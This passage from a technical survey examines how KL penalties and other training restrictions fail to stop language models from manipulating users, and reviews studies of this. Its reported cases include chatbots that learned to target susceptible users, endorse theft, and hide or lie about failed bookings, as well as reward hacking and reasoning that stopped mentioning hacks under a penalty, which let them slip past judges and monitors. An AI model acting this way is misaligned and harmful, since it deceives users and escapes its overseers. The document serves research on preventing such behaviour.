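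For rare events, a sharper bound is available. If the reference manipulates with probability $q$ and the new policy with probability $p$, then

$$p \ln\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q} \le \kappa,$$

because sorting replies into two groups can't increase the divergence. This bound becomes empty only at $\ln(1/q)$ nats.

If the reference manipulates in 1 reply in 1,000, always manipulating requires a KL divergence from it of $\ln 1000$, or about 6.9 nats per reply. With a cap of 0.14 nats, Pinsker's inequality limits manipulation to 27% of replies and the sharper bound limits it to 4.8%, which sounds fairly safe.

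But the cap usually applies to an average over users. Suppose manipulation works on only 2% of them, a share researchers have used in experiments with simulated users, and the chatbot can tell who they are. If it manipulates those users in every reply and treats everyone else as the reference does, its average divergence from the reference is 0.02 × 6.9, or about 0.14 nats, so a limit on the average barely restrains it. Averaging over a conversation has the same effect, since one manipulative reply in 50 also averages 0.14 nats per reply.

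Training can produce a policy that targets susceptible users without anyone designing it. The policy that maximizes the penalized objective multiplies the reference probability of each reply by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales the results to sum to 1. If manipulation earns 1 extra point of reward from a susceptible user and nothing from anyone else, and $\beta$ is 0.1, the odds of manipulating a susceptible user rise by a factor of $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. The rate for those users goes from 0.1% to 96%, while everyone else's stays at 0.1%. Keeping the rate for susceptible users below 1% would require a $\beta$ of at least 0.43, which would also penalize every useful change more than four times as heavily.

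A separate cap on each prompt would limit manipulation of the susceptible users to 4.8% of replies, but it would also prevent large improvements on the prompts where the reference does badly.

### A reference that only imitates people

The trusted policy is often a person or a group of people, and the reference model is a prediction of what they would do. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that a policy can stay close to the prediction without staying close to the people. Suppose a counselor never manipulates, but a model of the counselor manipulates 0.1% of the time because its data can't rule manipulation out. A policy identical to the model has zero divergence from the model but infinite divergence from the counselor.

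Their main theorem concerns an idealized predictor that uses every computable explanation of its data and gives simple ones more weight. After an event that never occurred in the training data, some policy earns nearly the maximum reward while its total divergence from this predictor stays small. The bound on that divergence depends mainly on how briefly the reward and the new event can be described, and more training data helps only because simple new events gradually become rarer. The predictor still assigns some probability to people behaving in a simple new way in unfamiliar circumstances, and an optimizer can exploit this.

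No computer can run this predictor, so Cohen and colleagues looked for similar behavior in a real model, Mixtral-8x7B. One copy played a student, and training rewarded another, the teacher, when the student's replies had positive sentiment. The teacher had a fixed budget of 10 or 20 nats for a whole conversation of 256 tokens. It learned to stay silent, and the student then stayed silent too. The sentiment model scored the student's silence as neutral, which was higher than the average score for real conversation. The teacher used much of its budget on the first few empty replies. After that, silence used almost none of it, because Mixtral predicts that a teacher who has been silent will stay silent.

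A judge model preferred the original Mixtral's conversations to those of the 20-nat teacher 88.7% of the time. With the same total budget, longer conversations contained at least as large a share of empty replies, so Cohen and colleagues advise developers to track total divergence instead of divergence per token. A manipulative chatbot could use its budget in a similar way, diverging once to establish a tone that the reference model would then continue.

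Their proposed remedy is a "pessimistic" reference. It gives each action the lowest probability that any still-plausible model of the person assigns to it, and gives the leftover probability to asking for help. If the true model is among the plausible ones, the system's divergence from this reference is at least as large as its divergence from the person. Nobody yet knows how to compute a good approximation, and the system may have to ask for help often.

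### Rewards with heavy-tailed errors

Even with a perfectly trustworthy reference, a KL limit can fail if the reward is sometimes wildly wrong. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) divide the reward into true value plus error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding $t$ falls more slowly than any exponential as $t$ grows. They prove that if the reward is heavy-tailed, some policy achieves an arbitrarily high average reward at an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference. If the error causes the heavy tail, that policy may have no more true value than the reference.

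The construction gives replies with a reward above $t$ a total probability of $1/t$, which raises the average reward by about 1 point or more. Suppose the reference exceeds $t$ with probability $t^{-3}$. The change then adds about 0.013 nats of KL divergence from the reference at $t = 1{,}000$, and only 0.00003 at $t = 1{,}000{,}000$. If the reference is light-tailed and the probability is $e^{-t}$ instead, the change adds about 1 nat in both cases. As $t$ grows, the policy picks these replies less often, which lowers the divergence, but they also become so rare under the reference that the two effects roughly cancel.

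With light tails, a limit on divergence also limits the achievable reward. Kwa and colleagues also prove that, in this case, weakening the penalty raises the true value without bound if the error is independent of the true value and the true value has no upper limit.

Tests of two open reward models found no clear heavy tails. One of them, Starling 7B-alpha, gave roughly normally distributed scores to 16,000 replies from Llama 7B-chat. A search for extreme inputs found some with higher scores, but using the best of them 1% of the time would add 13.35 nats of KL divergence from the trusted policy and raise the average score by less than 0.03. A stronger search might find worse cases. A bounded reward, such as a thumbs-up, rules out this failure.

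For manipulation, the more doubtful assumption is that error is independent of true value. A reply that gets a high rating by misleading the user has a large error because its true value is low. A KL limit can also fail without heavy tails, as it does for the chatbot that targets 2% of users, which gains only 1 point from each manipulative reply.

### Limiting the situations a policy reaches

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) changes both what the limit compares and how it measures distance. The usual penalty compares the actions two policies would take in the same situation. The paper instead compares occupancy measures, which give the share of time a policy spends in each situation taking each action, with later time counting for less.

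In the news example, suppose the reference pushes 1 user in 1,000 on day 1, serves the rest, and shows extreme content to anyone narrow. Another policy pushes everyone on day 1 and then acts exactly like the reference. Its actions diverge from the reference's by 6.9 nats on day 1 and by zero on the other nine days, an average of 0.69 nats a day. But narrow users account for 90% of all days under this policy, compared with 0.09% under the reference. If all days count equally, the divergence between the occupancy measures is 6.9 nats.

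For distance, Laidlaw and colleagues use the chi-squared divergence,

$$\chi^2(\mu_\pi \,\|\, \mu_0) = \mathbb{E}_{\mu_\pi}\left[\frac{\mu_\pi}{\mu_0} - 1\right],$$

where $\mu_\pi$ and $\mu_0$ are the occupancy measures of the new policy and the reference. It averages the ratio itself instead of its logarithm, so it punishes a large increase in something rare much more severely. The chatbot example shows the difference.

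| Who is manipulated | KL (nats) | Chi-squared |
|---|---|---|
| every user, in 2.1% of replies | 0.04 | 0.4 |
| only the susceptible 2%, in every reply | 0.14 | 20 |
| every user, in every reply | 6.9 | 999 |

The guarantee assumes that the reward used in training, the proxy, has a positive correlation $r$ with the true reward under the reference policy. It also assumes that the new policy never enters a situation the reference never enters. Let $\Delta_{\text{proxy}}$ and $\Delta_{\text{true}}$ be the changes in average reward relative to the reference, each in standard deviations. Then

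$$\Delta_{\text{true}} \ge \frac{1}{r}\left(\Delta_{\text{proxy}} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right).$$

The theorem follows from splitting the standardized proxy into $r$ times the standardized true reward plus $\sqrt{1-r^2}$ times a remainder that is uncorrelated with the true reward under the reference. A policy can raise the proxy by raising either part. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, it can't raise the average remainder by more than $\sqrt{\chi^2}$, so any proxy gain beyond $\sqrt{1-r^2}\sqrt{\chi^2}$ must come from the true reward. With a correlation of 0.9, the targeted chatbot would have to raise the proxy by more than 1.95 standard deviations before the theorem guaranteed any improvement in the true reward.

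The theorem can certify a policy, but it doesn't guarantee that a certifiable improvement exists. Setting the penalty correctly requires knowing $r$, which depends on a true reward that nobody can observe. The result also concerns only an average, like a budget on expected cost. Still, Laidlaw and colleagues show that almost no limit on action distributions can give a comparable guarantee in general.

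The method was tested in simulations of traffic control, pandemic policy and insulin dosing, in a small grid world, and in RLHF with a larger reward model standing in for the true reward. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, where higher is better.

| Training | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Insulin (thousands) | RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 |
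| proxy reward, no limit | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 |
| KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 |
| chi-squared penalty on situations and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 16.94 |

The insulin task most resembles gradual influence on a person. Giving slightly less insulin than the reference each time hardly changes the distribution of actions, but it eventually takes the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. In RLHF, the two kinds of comparison are equivalent because the model writes a single reply, and chi-squared did little better than KL. Laidlaw and colleagues chose the best penalty strength for each method by its true reward, which a real designer couldn't do. Their method also needs a second network trained to distinguish the two policies' situations. For a recommender, that network's input would include clicks and posts, but not the user's beliefs.

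*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) applies a chi-squared penalty to systems that write several replies and select among them with a reward model. The penalty keeps any reply from becoming more than roughly $R_{\max}/\beta$ times as likely as under the reference, where $R_{\max}$ is the highest possible reward. With a maximum reward of 1 and a $\beta$ of 0.1, this factor is about 10 instead of 22,000, so about 1% of replies to a susceptible user would be manipulative instead of 96%.

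### Results from 2025 and 2026

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) report in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that some developers, including the GLM-4.5 and Olmo teams, have dropped the KL penalty for tasks where a program can check the answer. Their results suggest why. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with such a check solved 72.9% of grade-school math problems without the penalty and 72.4% with it. When another language model judged the answers instead, the unpenalized model learned to fool the judge and solved only 1.9%, compared with 55.5% under the penalty. A chatbot rated by its users is more like the second case. With the language model as judge, Ackermann and colleagues got 67.8% by replacing the KL penalty with one on the size of the training gradient, which steers training away from narrow peaks in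 the reward.

The KL penalty can also block harmless learning. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, studied models that become harmful on many topics after training on bad advice about one. For a model trained on bad medical advice, a KL penalty cut misaligned answers to general questions from 19.75% to 1.58%. But the same penalty kept a model from learning arithmetic with the operators swapped, where it scored 0–1% on the three swapped versions, compared with 30–38% without the penalty. On questions in Faroese, a more realistic new task, the penalty did no harm. GX-Chen et al. (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse*, identify another drawback, that the objective itself reduces the variety of a model's outputs.

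A penalty on text may also affect what a model writes about its behavior. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports that a 32-billion-parameter Olmo model wrote unfaithful reasoning more often with a KL penalty than without one. One possible reason is that openly describing a shortcut also departs from the reference policy.

Another approach restricts changes to the model's weights rather than to its outputs. In *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026) first train the model briefly on clean examples and record how each weight matrix changes. They use singular value decomposition to split each change into directions ordered by size, and keep only the top one, five or ten. During reinforcement learning, they project every update onto these trusted directions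 and discard the rest of the update.

The test used a 3-billion-parameter model on math problems that contained an exploitable shortcut. Every run also had a small KL penalty (coefficient 0.001).

| Method | Peak true reward | After 1 epoch | After 2 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.505 | 0.190 | 0.00 |
| gradient regularization | 0.509 | 0.39 | 0.00 |
| projection, 1 direction | 0.522 | 0.516 | 0.514 |
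| projection, 10 directions | 0.541 | 0.532 | 0.510 |

Under ordinary training, the model exploited the shortcut almost fully within about 50 steps. With five or ten trusted directions, this took until about step 200, and with one direction it hadn't happened by step 400. The projection therefore delays shortcut-taking, but less so when more directions are allowed. These results are preliminary and come from one model and one kind of shortcut. Using the method against manipulation would require clean examples of honest help, and it's unclear whether honest and manipulative persuasion would change the weights in different directions.

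### When the reference already manipulates

A KL penalty discourages removing a fault from the reference policy as well as adding one. If the reference manipulates in half its replies, a policy that never manipulates has a KL divergence from it of $\ln 2$, or 0.69 nats per reply. If the reference manipulates in 999 replies out of 1,000, the divergence is 6.9 nats, the same as between a policy that always manipulates and a reference that does so once in 1,000 replies.

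The penalty doesn't necessarily keep the fault at its original level either. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) analyze replies to users who state a false belief. Under the optimal penalized policy, agreement with the belief increases exactly when agreeing replies have a higher average $e^{r/\beta}$ than correcting replies under the reference. Shapira and colleagues used public reward models to score 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each prompt. For roughly 30–40% of prompts, the agreeing replies had the higher average reward. Selecting the highest-scoring of several replies made agreement more common on those prompts and less common on the rest.

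They derive the smallest correction that prevents an increase, which is to subtract

$$\lambda = \beta \ln \frac{m_{\text{agree}}}{m_{\text{correct}}}$$

from the reward of every agreeing reply whenever this number is positive. The two $m$ terms are the averages of $e^{r/\beta}$ for each kind of reply. The correction needs a reliable detector of agreement, and Shapira and colleagues haven't tested it in training. Suppose the reference agrees with a false belief 30% of the time, agreeing earns 0.1 points more than correcting, and $\beta$ is 0.1. Ordinary penalized training raises the rate to 54%. With the correction, it stays at 30%, so the model continues to mislead those users as often as the reference did.

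## Do trained language models respect the restrictions?

The proofs behind these restrictions mostly describe optimal policies, but training produces a policy that did well on its training cases. The trained policy may manipulate people even when the optimal policy has no incentive to, either because it retains behavior learned in earlier training or because the training cases never ruled manipulation out. The difference between the two policies is large for language models, since nobody can list all the conversations they will have.

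### How a trained policy can exceed its limit

Suppose a designer limits influence to a budget $d$ and then trains a policy. Let $M_{\text{train}}$ be the influence that the designer measured on the training cases, $J_{\text{train}}$ the influence that really occurred there, and $J_{\text{use}}$ the influence on the people who later use the system. The excess over the budget in use is then exactly

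$$J_{\text{use}} - d = (J_{\text{use}} - J_{\text{train}}) + (J_{\text{train}} - M_{\text{train}}) + (M_{\text{train}} - d).$$

If $M_{\text{train}} - d$ is positive, training stopped before it found a policy within the limit. If $J_{\text{train}} - M_{\text{train}}$ is positive, the measure missed some influence. If $J_{\text{use}} - J_{\text{train}}$ is positive, the model probably learned a rule that agrees with the restriction only on the training cases.

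The news recommender, with its budget of 3 narrow days per user, can fail in each of these ways.

| What went wrong | Measured in training | True in training | True in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| training stopped in a round when the recommender pushed everyone | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| the recommender padded six of the nine narrow days so that they counted as varied | 3 | 9 | 9 |
| the recommender learned to leave only new accounts alone | 0 | 0 | 4.5 |

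In the last row, the recommender originally pushed everyone, and the company retrained it only on new accounts. "Never push" and "never push new accounts" score the same in that training, so the data doesn't favor the first rule, which is the one the company wanted. Half of the accounts in use are old, and each of those users spends nine days narrow.

Fixing one of these failures can make another worse. More training helps a policy that hasn't yet come within its limit, but if the measure is flawed, it also gives the policy more time to learn to exploit the flaw. Neither more training nor a better measure helps if the training cases are too narrow. This can happen even when the restricted quantity is easy to count, as with the math models that stayed close to their length budgets in training but exceeded them on other problems.

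### A chatbot trained on its users' ratings

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes the experiment closest to the situation the restrictions are meant for. The researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, on ratings from simulated users. The model had already received safety training and behaved well before the experiment, apart from giving some bad advice and tending to agree with people's politics.

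In each round, the model talked with many simulated users. Another language model played the users and rated the replies from 1 to 10. The top 1/16 of conversations by rating counted as a thumbs up, and the bottom 1/16 as a thumbs down. A method called Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO) then made replies like those with a thumbs up more likely and replies like those with a thumbs down less likely. The process repeated with the updated model until ratings stopped rising.

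The conversations came from four settings, with about 128,000 different openings in all.

| Setting | Situation | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| therapy | the user wants to give in to a temptation such as gambling, smoking or theft | to encourage it |
| booking | the booking tool fails, which the user can't see | to claim success, carry on as if nothing had happened, or talk the user out of booking |
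| advice | the user is unsure whether to try something harmful, and gives higher ratings later if they do | to leave out the risks, so that more users try it |
| politics | the user's question reveals a political opinion | to agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

These behaviors appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training went on. In one conversation, a pharmacist with a lottery habit was thinking of taking medication from work and selling it to buy tickets. The trained model called the plan clever and explained how to keep colleagues from noticing. Google's Gemma-2 models, with up to 27 billion parameters, also became much more harmful under the same training.

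Williams and colleagues acknowledge that parts of their setup are unrealistic. For instance, the booking tool always fails, and users who try something harmful always enjoy it. The researchers wanted to find out whether ordinary training on ratings can produce manipulation, not how often it does so in real products. They used no human users, partly because exposing people to a manipulative model would be unethical.

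### Singling out susceptible users

Many people who ask a counselor for help would rate an uncomfortable truth above flattery, so Williams and colleagues reran the therapy setting with a mix of users, only some of whom rewarded encouragement. Before each conversation, the model saw notes on the user. The notes implied that susceptible users were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot, and that the others made their own decisions.

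Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, training produced a model that encouraged harmful behavior in those users and gave everyone else appropriate advice. Maximizing the average rating requires treating the two groups differently, so an optimal policy would behave this way. The fault is therefore in the objective, which training optimized successfully.

In follow-up experiments where half of the users were susceptible, one version of the notes differed only in the user's favorite color, red for susceptible users and blue for the others. The model still learned to target the red group, even though these notes didn't mention gullibility, and it did so faster than with the original notes. Williams and colleagues suggest that describing someone as gullible may make a safety-trained model more careful with that person, which slows its discovery of harmful replies.

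Removing the notes altogether didn't protect users either. When the only clues were subtle differences in the user's first message, the model had trouble telling susceptible users from the others in one-turn conversations but not in two-turn ones. When even the first messages were identical, the model could identify susceptible users only from the conversation itself, and it behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with them and 20% of conversations with the others.

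A company that trains on the judgments of paid raters has some protection against manipulation. The model usually has no information about the rater who will judge a reply, so it can learn only tricks that work on raters in general. This protection comes from limiting what the model observes, and it disappears if the raters chat with the model themselves.

### Safety data and filters

Williams and colleagues tried two ways to keep the benefits of user ratings without the manipulation. Both are informal restrictions, with no budget, baseline or proof. The experiment didn't test any of the formal methods, such as a constrained Markov decision process, a penalty on preference shift or a path-specific objective.

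In one approach, the researchers mixed ordinary safety training into every round. They converted two public collections of human judgments about helpful and harmful replies into positive and negative examples, and added them to the users' ratings. This did little to reduce the harmful behavior, even when safety data made up 75% of the training mix. A likely reason is that the two sources of data don't conflict. A model can refuse the dangerous requests in the safety data and still encourage a gambler who seems to want encouragement, because the safety data contain few conversations like this.

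The other approach was a filter. A separate model, GPT-4o-mini, read the conversations and removed harmful ones before training. The researchers compared four versions:

- a general instruction to identify harmful behavior
- a longer list of principles to judge by
- a harm score from 1 to 5, with removal of anything above 2
- the general instruction again, with the removed conversations added as negative examples

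Filtering often reduced harm, but no version was clearly the best, and using the harm score and the negative examples together didn't combine their advantages. In the booking setting, filtering changed how the model manipulated users. The model stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded and instead learned to raise doubts about the trip or event, so that the user would give up on booking and never ask about the error. A user who decides to stay home may never suspect anything, though they would probably have discovered a false confirmation eventually.

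In this setting, the judge could see the failed tool call, and its instructions said that the user couldn't see it and that hiding an error is an example of deception. The judge still let many of the discouraging replies through.

To find out why filtering worked so poorly, Williams and colleagues examined the conversations that passed the filter. In the booking and advice settings, harmful behavior was still common because the judge failed to recognize it, which is a measurement error. In the therapy and politics settings, the judge had removed most of the harmful conversations, and those that remained were borderline cases it had classified as harmless. The model still learned to give plainly harmful replies. It had learned a broader rule than the approved examples called for, perhaps something like "support whatever the user wants". A better judge would therefore have helped with bookings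 but might have made little difference in therapy.

Selecting the highest-rated conversations also makes a filter less effective. In most runs, each round sampled 160 conversations per environment and used the top ten as positive examples. Suppose 16 of the 160 are harmful, all 16 are rated above the rest, and the judge removes 90% of them before the selection. On average, 1.6 harmful conversations survive, and all of them become positive examples. Harmful conversations then make up 16% of the examples, compared with 10% of the model's output, so training would still tend to make harm more common. Under these assumptions, the judge would have to remove more than 15 in 16 harmful conversations, or about 94%, for training to tend to make harm less common.

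### Tests that missed the damage

Existing tests may not catch such a model before release. Williams and colleagues ran their trained models through two published tests of sycophancy and one of toxic language. The sycophancy tests check, for example, whether a model changes a correct answer when the user suggests a wrong one, and whether it praises a poem more when the user claims to have written it. The scores often barely differed from the original model's, even for models trained entirely on susceptible users. For the model trained with 2% susceptible users, there was no difference.

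The harmful behavior did carry over to some other situations. For example, a model trained only in the advice setting also lied about bookings. The standard tests apparently didn't include the circumstances that trigger the behavior. A model that behaves badly only with susceptible users will pass any test without such users.

Training on safety data made harmful behavior harder to detect. Models trained with it scored better on the tests than models trained without it but were about as harmful in therapy conversations, so a developer who relied on those scores would have concluded that the safety data had worked.

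Language-model judges could recognize the overt harm in the therapy and politics settings, but only when they read conversations like those used in training, which an outside evaluator wouldn't normally have. They were worse at recognizing the subtler steering in the booking and advice settings, which is why they had failed as filters there.

The model's written reasoning was also unreliable. Williams and colleagues asked the trained therapy model to think through its motives in a private scratchpad before replying. This almost never stopped it from giving a harmful reply. It usually justified the reply as good for the user, sometimes by misreading the user's situation. Training hadn't used the scratchpad, so the rewards for harmful replies had apparently affected the reasoning indirectly. The stated reasons may not have caused the replies, because a model's written reasoning need not reflect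 how it reached its answer.

### What the formal restrictions might have changed

The experiment tested no formal restriction, but its four settings are simple enough to work out which restrictions would have removed the incentive. Two candidates are a horizon of one reply and a path-specific objective that ignores any rating the model earns by changing the user's beliefs or choices.

| Setting | Source of the higher rating | With a horizon of one reply | Ignoring changed beliefs and choices |
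|---|---|---|---|
| therapy | the user likes hearing an existing wish endorsed | incentive remains | incentive remains |
| politics | the user likes hearing an existing opinion endorsed | incentive remains | incentive remains |
| booking | the user believes that the booking succeeded | incentive remains | incentive disappears |
| advice | the user does the harmful thing and then rates later replies higher | incentive disappears | incentive disappears |

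The model learned its most harmful behavior in the therapy conversations, which lasted only one turn, the shortest possible horizon. Only the advice setting rewarded the model for something that happened later. There, KTO used every reply in a highly rated conversation as a good example, so the reply that left out the risks got credit for the user's later satisfaction. Rating each reply on its own would have removed that credit.

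In the booking setting, the path-specific objective would have removed the reward for true confirmations along with false ones, because it leaves out what the user comes to believe about the booking. The honest and dishonest senders in Sahbane and colleagues' number game had the same problem.

The therapy setting is the hardest for all of these methods because the chatbot doesn't need to change the user to win approval. A person who already wants to gamble approves of being told to gamble. Williams and colleagues call this "feedback gaming" to distinguish it from deeper and more lasting changes in a person's preferences or values. A budget or penalty on preference shift would not restrain the chatbot as long as the user's wishes stayed the same, even if the user lost a lot of money. The complete ban on influence might forbid the encouragement if it strengthened the user's wish to gamble,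 but it would also forbid a good counselor's attempt to weaken that wish.

A limit on how far the trained model can move from the original model would apply to all four settings, since the original model seldom did most of these things. But a limit on the average over all users does little to protect a susceptible 2% of them.

These conclusions are about incentives, and a trained model might not behave accordingly. Williams and colleagues cite formal proposals, including path-specific objectives and the penalty on preference shift, but consider it unclear whether any would be enough without unrealistic assumptions.

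The experiment also provides little evidence about slow manipulation. Williams and colleagues tried horizons of up to ten steps, but training became unstable and produced no more harm than it did with horizons of one or two. They attribute this to a weak training method and expect better ones to make manipulation more effective. If they are right, training's failure to reach an optimum protected the simulated users from more effective manipulation.

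### Ratings from real users

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examines whether real people reward this kind of behavior in conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant. The paper calls a person "disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgments are not authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values. This concept is wider than manipulation, because people often ask for what disempowers them. For example, some users had Claude write every message to a romantic partner, sent each one unchanged and came back for the next.

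Automated classifiers checked 1.5 million conversations for the potential to disempower the user. The most common severe form, a serious risk of distorting the user's view of reality, occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. Users usually took an active part by asking the model to confirm a belief and then building on its answer.

The ratings came from a separate sample of more than 500,000 interactions that users had marked with a thumbs up or a thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential to disempower the user had a higher thumbs-up rate than average. The rate was also above average when the user appeared to have adopted a false belief. But it was well below average when the user had apparently acted on the assistant's words or judgments against their own values, and these conversations often contained expressions of regret, such as "it wasn't me".

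Users therefore seem to penalize harm in their ratings when they notice it and reward it when they don't. This resembles the case of Bob, who approves of conspiracy theories once he believes them. Williams and colleagues had to assume that real feedback can favor harmful influence, and this finding is direct evidence that it can. The evidence is not conclusive, because people who leave ratings may differ from other users, and the same users might have rated a more careful reply just as highly.

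Companies rarely train on raw ratings alone. They usually train a reward model, also called a preference model, and often train it to favor honesty and harmlessness as well. Sharma and colleagues tested whether such a model would discourage disempowering replies. They had Claude Opus 4.5 write 3,600 conversations that might elicit such replies, then kept the 360 that drew the most disempowering replies from a smaller Claude model instructed to give them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 replies to each of these conversations, and the researchers used the preference model to pick the best reply from varying numbers of them.

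If the preference model discouraged disempowerment, disempowering replies would become rarer as it chose from more candidates, and if it favored disempowerment, they would become more common. The rate did not change much in either direction. For comparison, the researchers also selected replies with two artificial models, one that avoided disempowering replies whenever it could and one that always preferred them.

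The standard preference model was thus safer than raw ratings might suggest, but it provided no real protection. This finding covers only the objective, since Sharma and colleagues didn't train an assistant on these scores. Choosing the best of 32 replies is also fairly weak optimization. By a standard formula, it moves the policy at most about 2.5 nats from the original model. Longer training could move it further and find replies unlike any of the 32. The prompts were synthetic, and all of the models came from one company.

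### Instructions as restrictions

The easiest way to restrict a chatbot is to tell it what not to do. *CogManip* (Yue, Yan et al., 2026) provides some evidence on how instructions affect manipulation. Its benchmark has 1,000 scenarios in which an assistant advises a simulated user about matters such as purchases, career plans or emotional problems. Each scenario gives the user a personality with particular weaknesses and the assistant a hidden instruction that states its main objective. After four turns of conversation, a judge model scores the assistant from 0 to 10 on each of 15 manipulation strategies, including false urgency, invented facts and emotional blackmail.

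Four of the 13 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Qwen3.6-Plus and DeepSeek-V3.2, averaged more than 30 points out of a possible 150. They were also among the most capable models tested, but the similarly capable GPT-5.4 scored lower. Yue and colleagues infer that, with good training, a model can be capable without being manipulative.

In further tests on DeepSeek-V3.2, both harmful and benign instructions strongly changed the model's choice of tactics. This suggests that a well-written instruction can reduce manipulation. But an instruction restricts a model only while it is in place, and the company that deploys a chatbot usually writes the instructions and may profit from false urgency. A restriction built into the training objective is meant to hold whatever the instructions are, but *CogManip* doesn't test one.

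Training may also have made manipulation subtler. Two of the benchmark's 15 strategies, flatly denying a fact and insisting on a falsehood when challenged, never occurred in its 13,000 conversations. Yue and colleagues think ordinary safety training heavily penalizes such open confrontation. Vague answers and attempts to change how the user sees a situation were much more common. Filtering had a similar effect on the booking assistant, which stopped lying and began to discourage people instead. *CogManip* didn't compare the same models before and after safety training, however, so its explanation is untested.

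All of these scores depend on how well a judge model detects manipulation. The judge was GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model that also played the user. If it misses a tactic, the benchmark will rate the model that uses the tactic as harmless.

### A restriction learned too broadly

Other studies of trained restrictions are relevant to manipulation only by analogy, but they let researchers check exactly whether a model complies. Agarwal (2026), in *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?*, trained Llama 3.1 8B to write recipes without garlic, butter, heavy cream, soy sauce or sugar. Training used 900 dishes, and testing used 100 others, including some from cuisines rare in training.

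One version of the training had the model imitate recipes in which a program had replaced the banned ingredients. Another used reinforcement learning, with a small KL penalty and a reward for each banned ingredient that a recipe left out. Agarwal asked each model which ingredients it would use in a dish, which ones a professional chef would use, and which of the chef's ingredients it would avoid.

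| Result on unseen dishes | Original model | Imitation | Reinforcement learning | Reward that depends on the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| leaves out all five ingredients in its own cooking | 4% | 90% | 92% | 3% |
| names at least one of them as something a chef would use | 93% | 36% | 14% | 91% |
| banned ingredients it lists as avoided (out of 5) | 0.48 | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.76 |

The models complied with the restriction very well on new dishes. But they had learned to avoid the words in every context, including when the question was about somebody else's cooking. The reward penalized every mention of the ingredients, so this broader rule scored just as well in training as the intended one. The KL penalty didn't prevent the loss of knowledge.

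A chatbot could learn a restriction on manipulation in the same way. If training penalizes talk of urgency or fear, the model may stop warning people about real deadlines, or become unable to explain a scam to someone who wants to avoid it.

The last column of the table shows the results of Agarwal's attempt to teach the model the distinction. Agarwal rewarded the model for leaving the ingredients out when the question was about its own cooking, and for including them when the question was about a chef's. The restriction was easy to measure and the best policy was obviously to do both, but training didn't find it. Whenever one behavior improved, the other got worse, and the model ended up including the ingredients almost everywhere. The run was small, with one model and 300 dishes, so a longer or better one might succeed. Still, a restriction on manipulation needs a much finer distinction,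 since the same sentence can be honest advice in one conversation and manipulation in another.

The results also suggest that asking a model what restrictions it follows is unreliable. After reinforcement learning, Agarwal's model reliably avoided the five ingredients but could name almost none of them as things it avoids. Adding 20 examples of correct answers to the imitation data didn't help. When asked directly what it would cook, the model predicted its own behavior fairly well, with 88% accuracy per ingredient, so the information was not lost. A developer would learn more by asking about particular cases than by asking for a list of rules.

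### A penalty that trained away the evidence

A second analogy comes from Google's safety work on Gemini 4 Argon, introduced in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026). Google analyzed a small training run, separate from its production models, in which a penalty had mistakenly been applied to the model's written reasoning. The concern was reward hacking. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026).

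| Change over the training run | Result |
|---|---|
| frequency of words related to hacking | down 61% |
| features of solutions that indicate hacking | up 26% |
| share of hacks that the reasoning didn't mention | from 11.2% to 36.4% |

If the features of the solutions are a fair guide to the number of hacks, there were about 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. The number not mentioned in the reasoning rose roughly fourfold, from about 11 to about 46. Someone who read only the reasoning would have thought the problem was shrinking.

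In a comparable run where the penalty no longer had access to the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed about constant. This is good evidence that the penalty itself made the model stop mentioning hacking. But the run was small, and the shortcuts didn't involve influencing anyone. Google assesses harmful manipulation in a separate part of its report, as a risk from people who misuse the model.

The analogy matters for any restriction that relies on reading what a model writes. A penalty on text that openly discusses influencing the user could reduce the discussion without reducing the influence. The designer would then record a lower $M_{\text{train}}$ while $J_{\text{train}}$ stayed the same or rose. A designer can reduce this risk by using the written reasoning to monitor the model but not to compute its reward, but then loses a direct way to train against bad intentions that appear in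 that reasoning.
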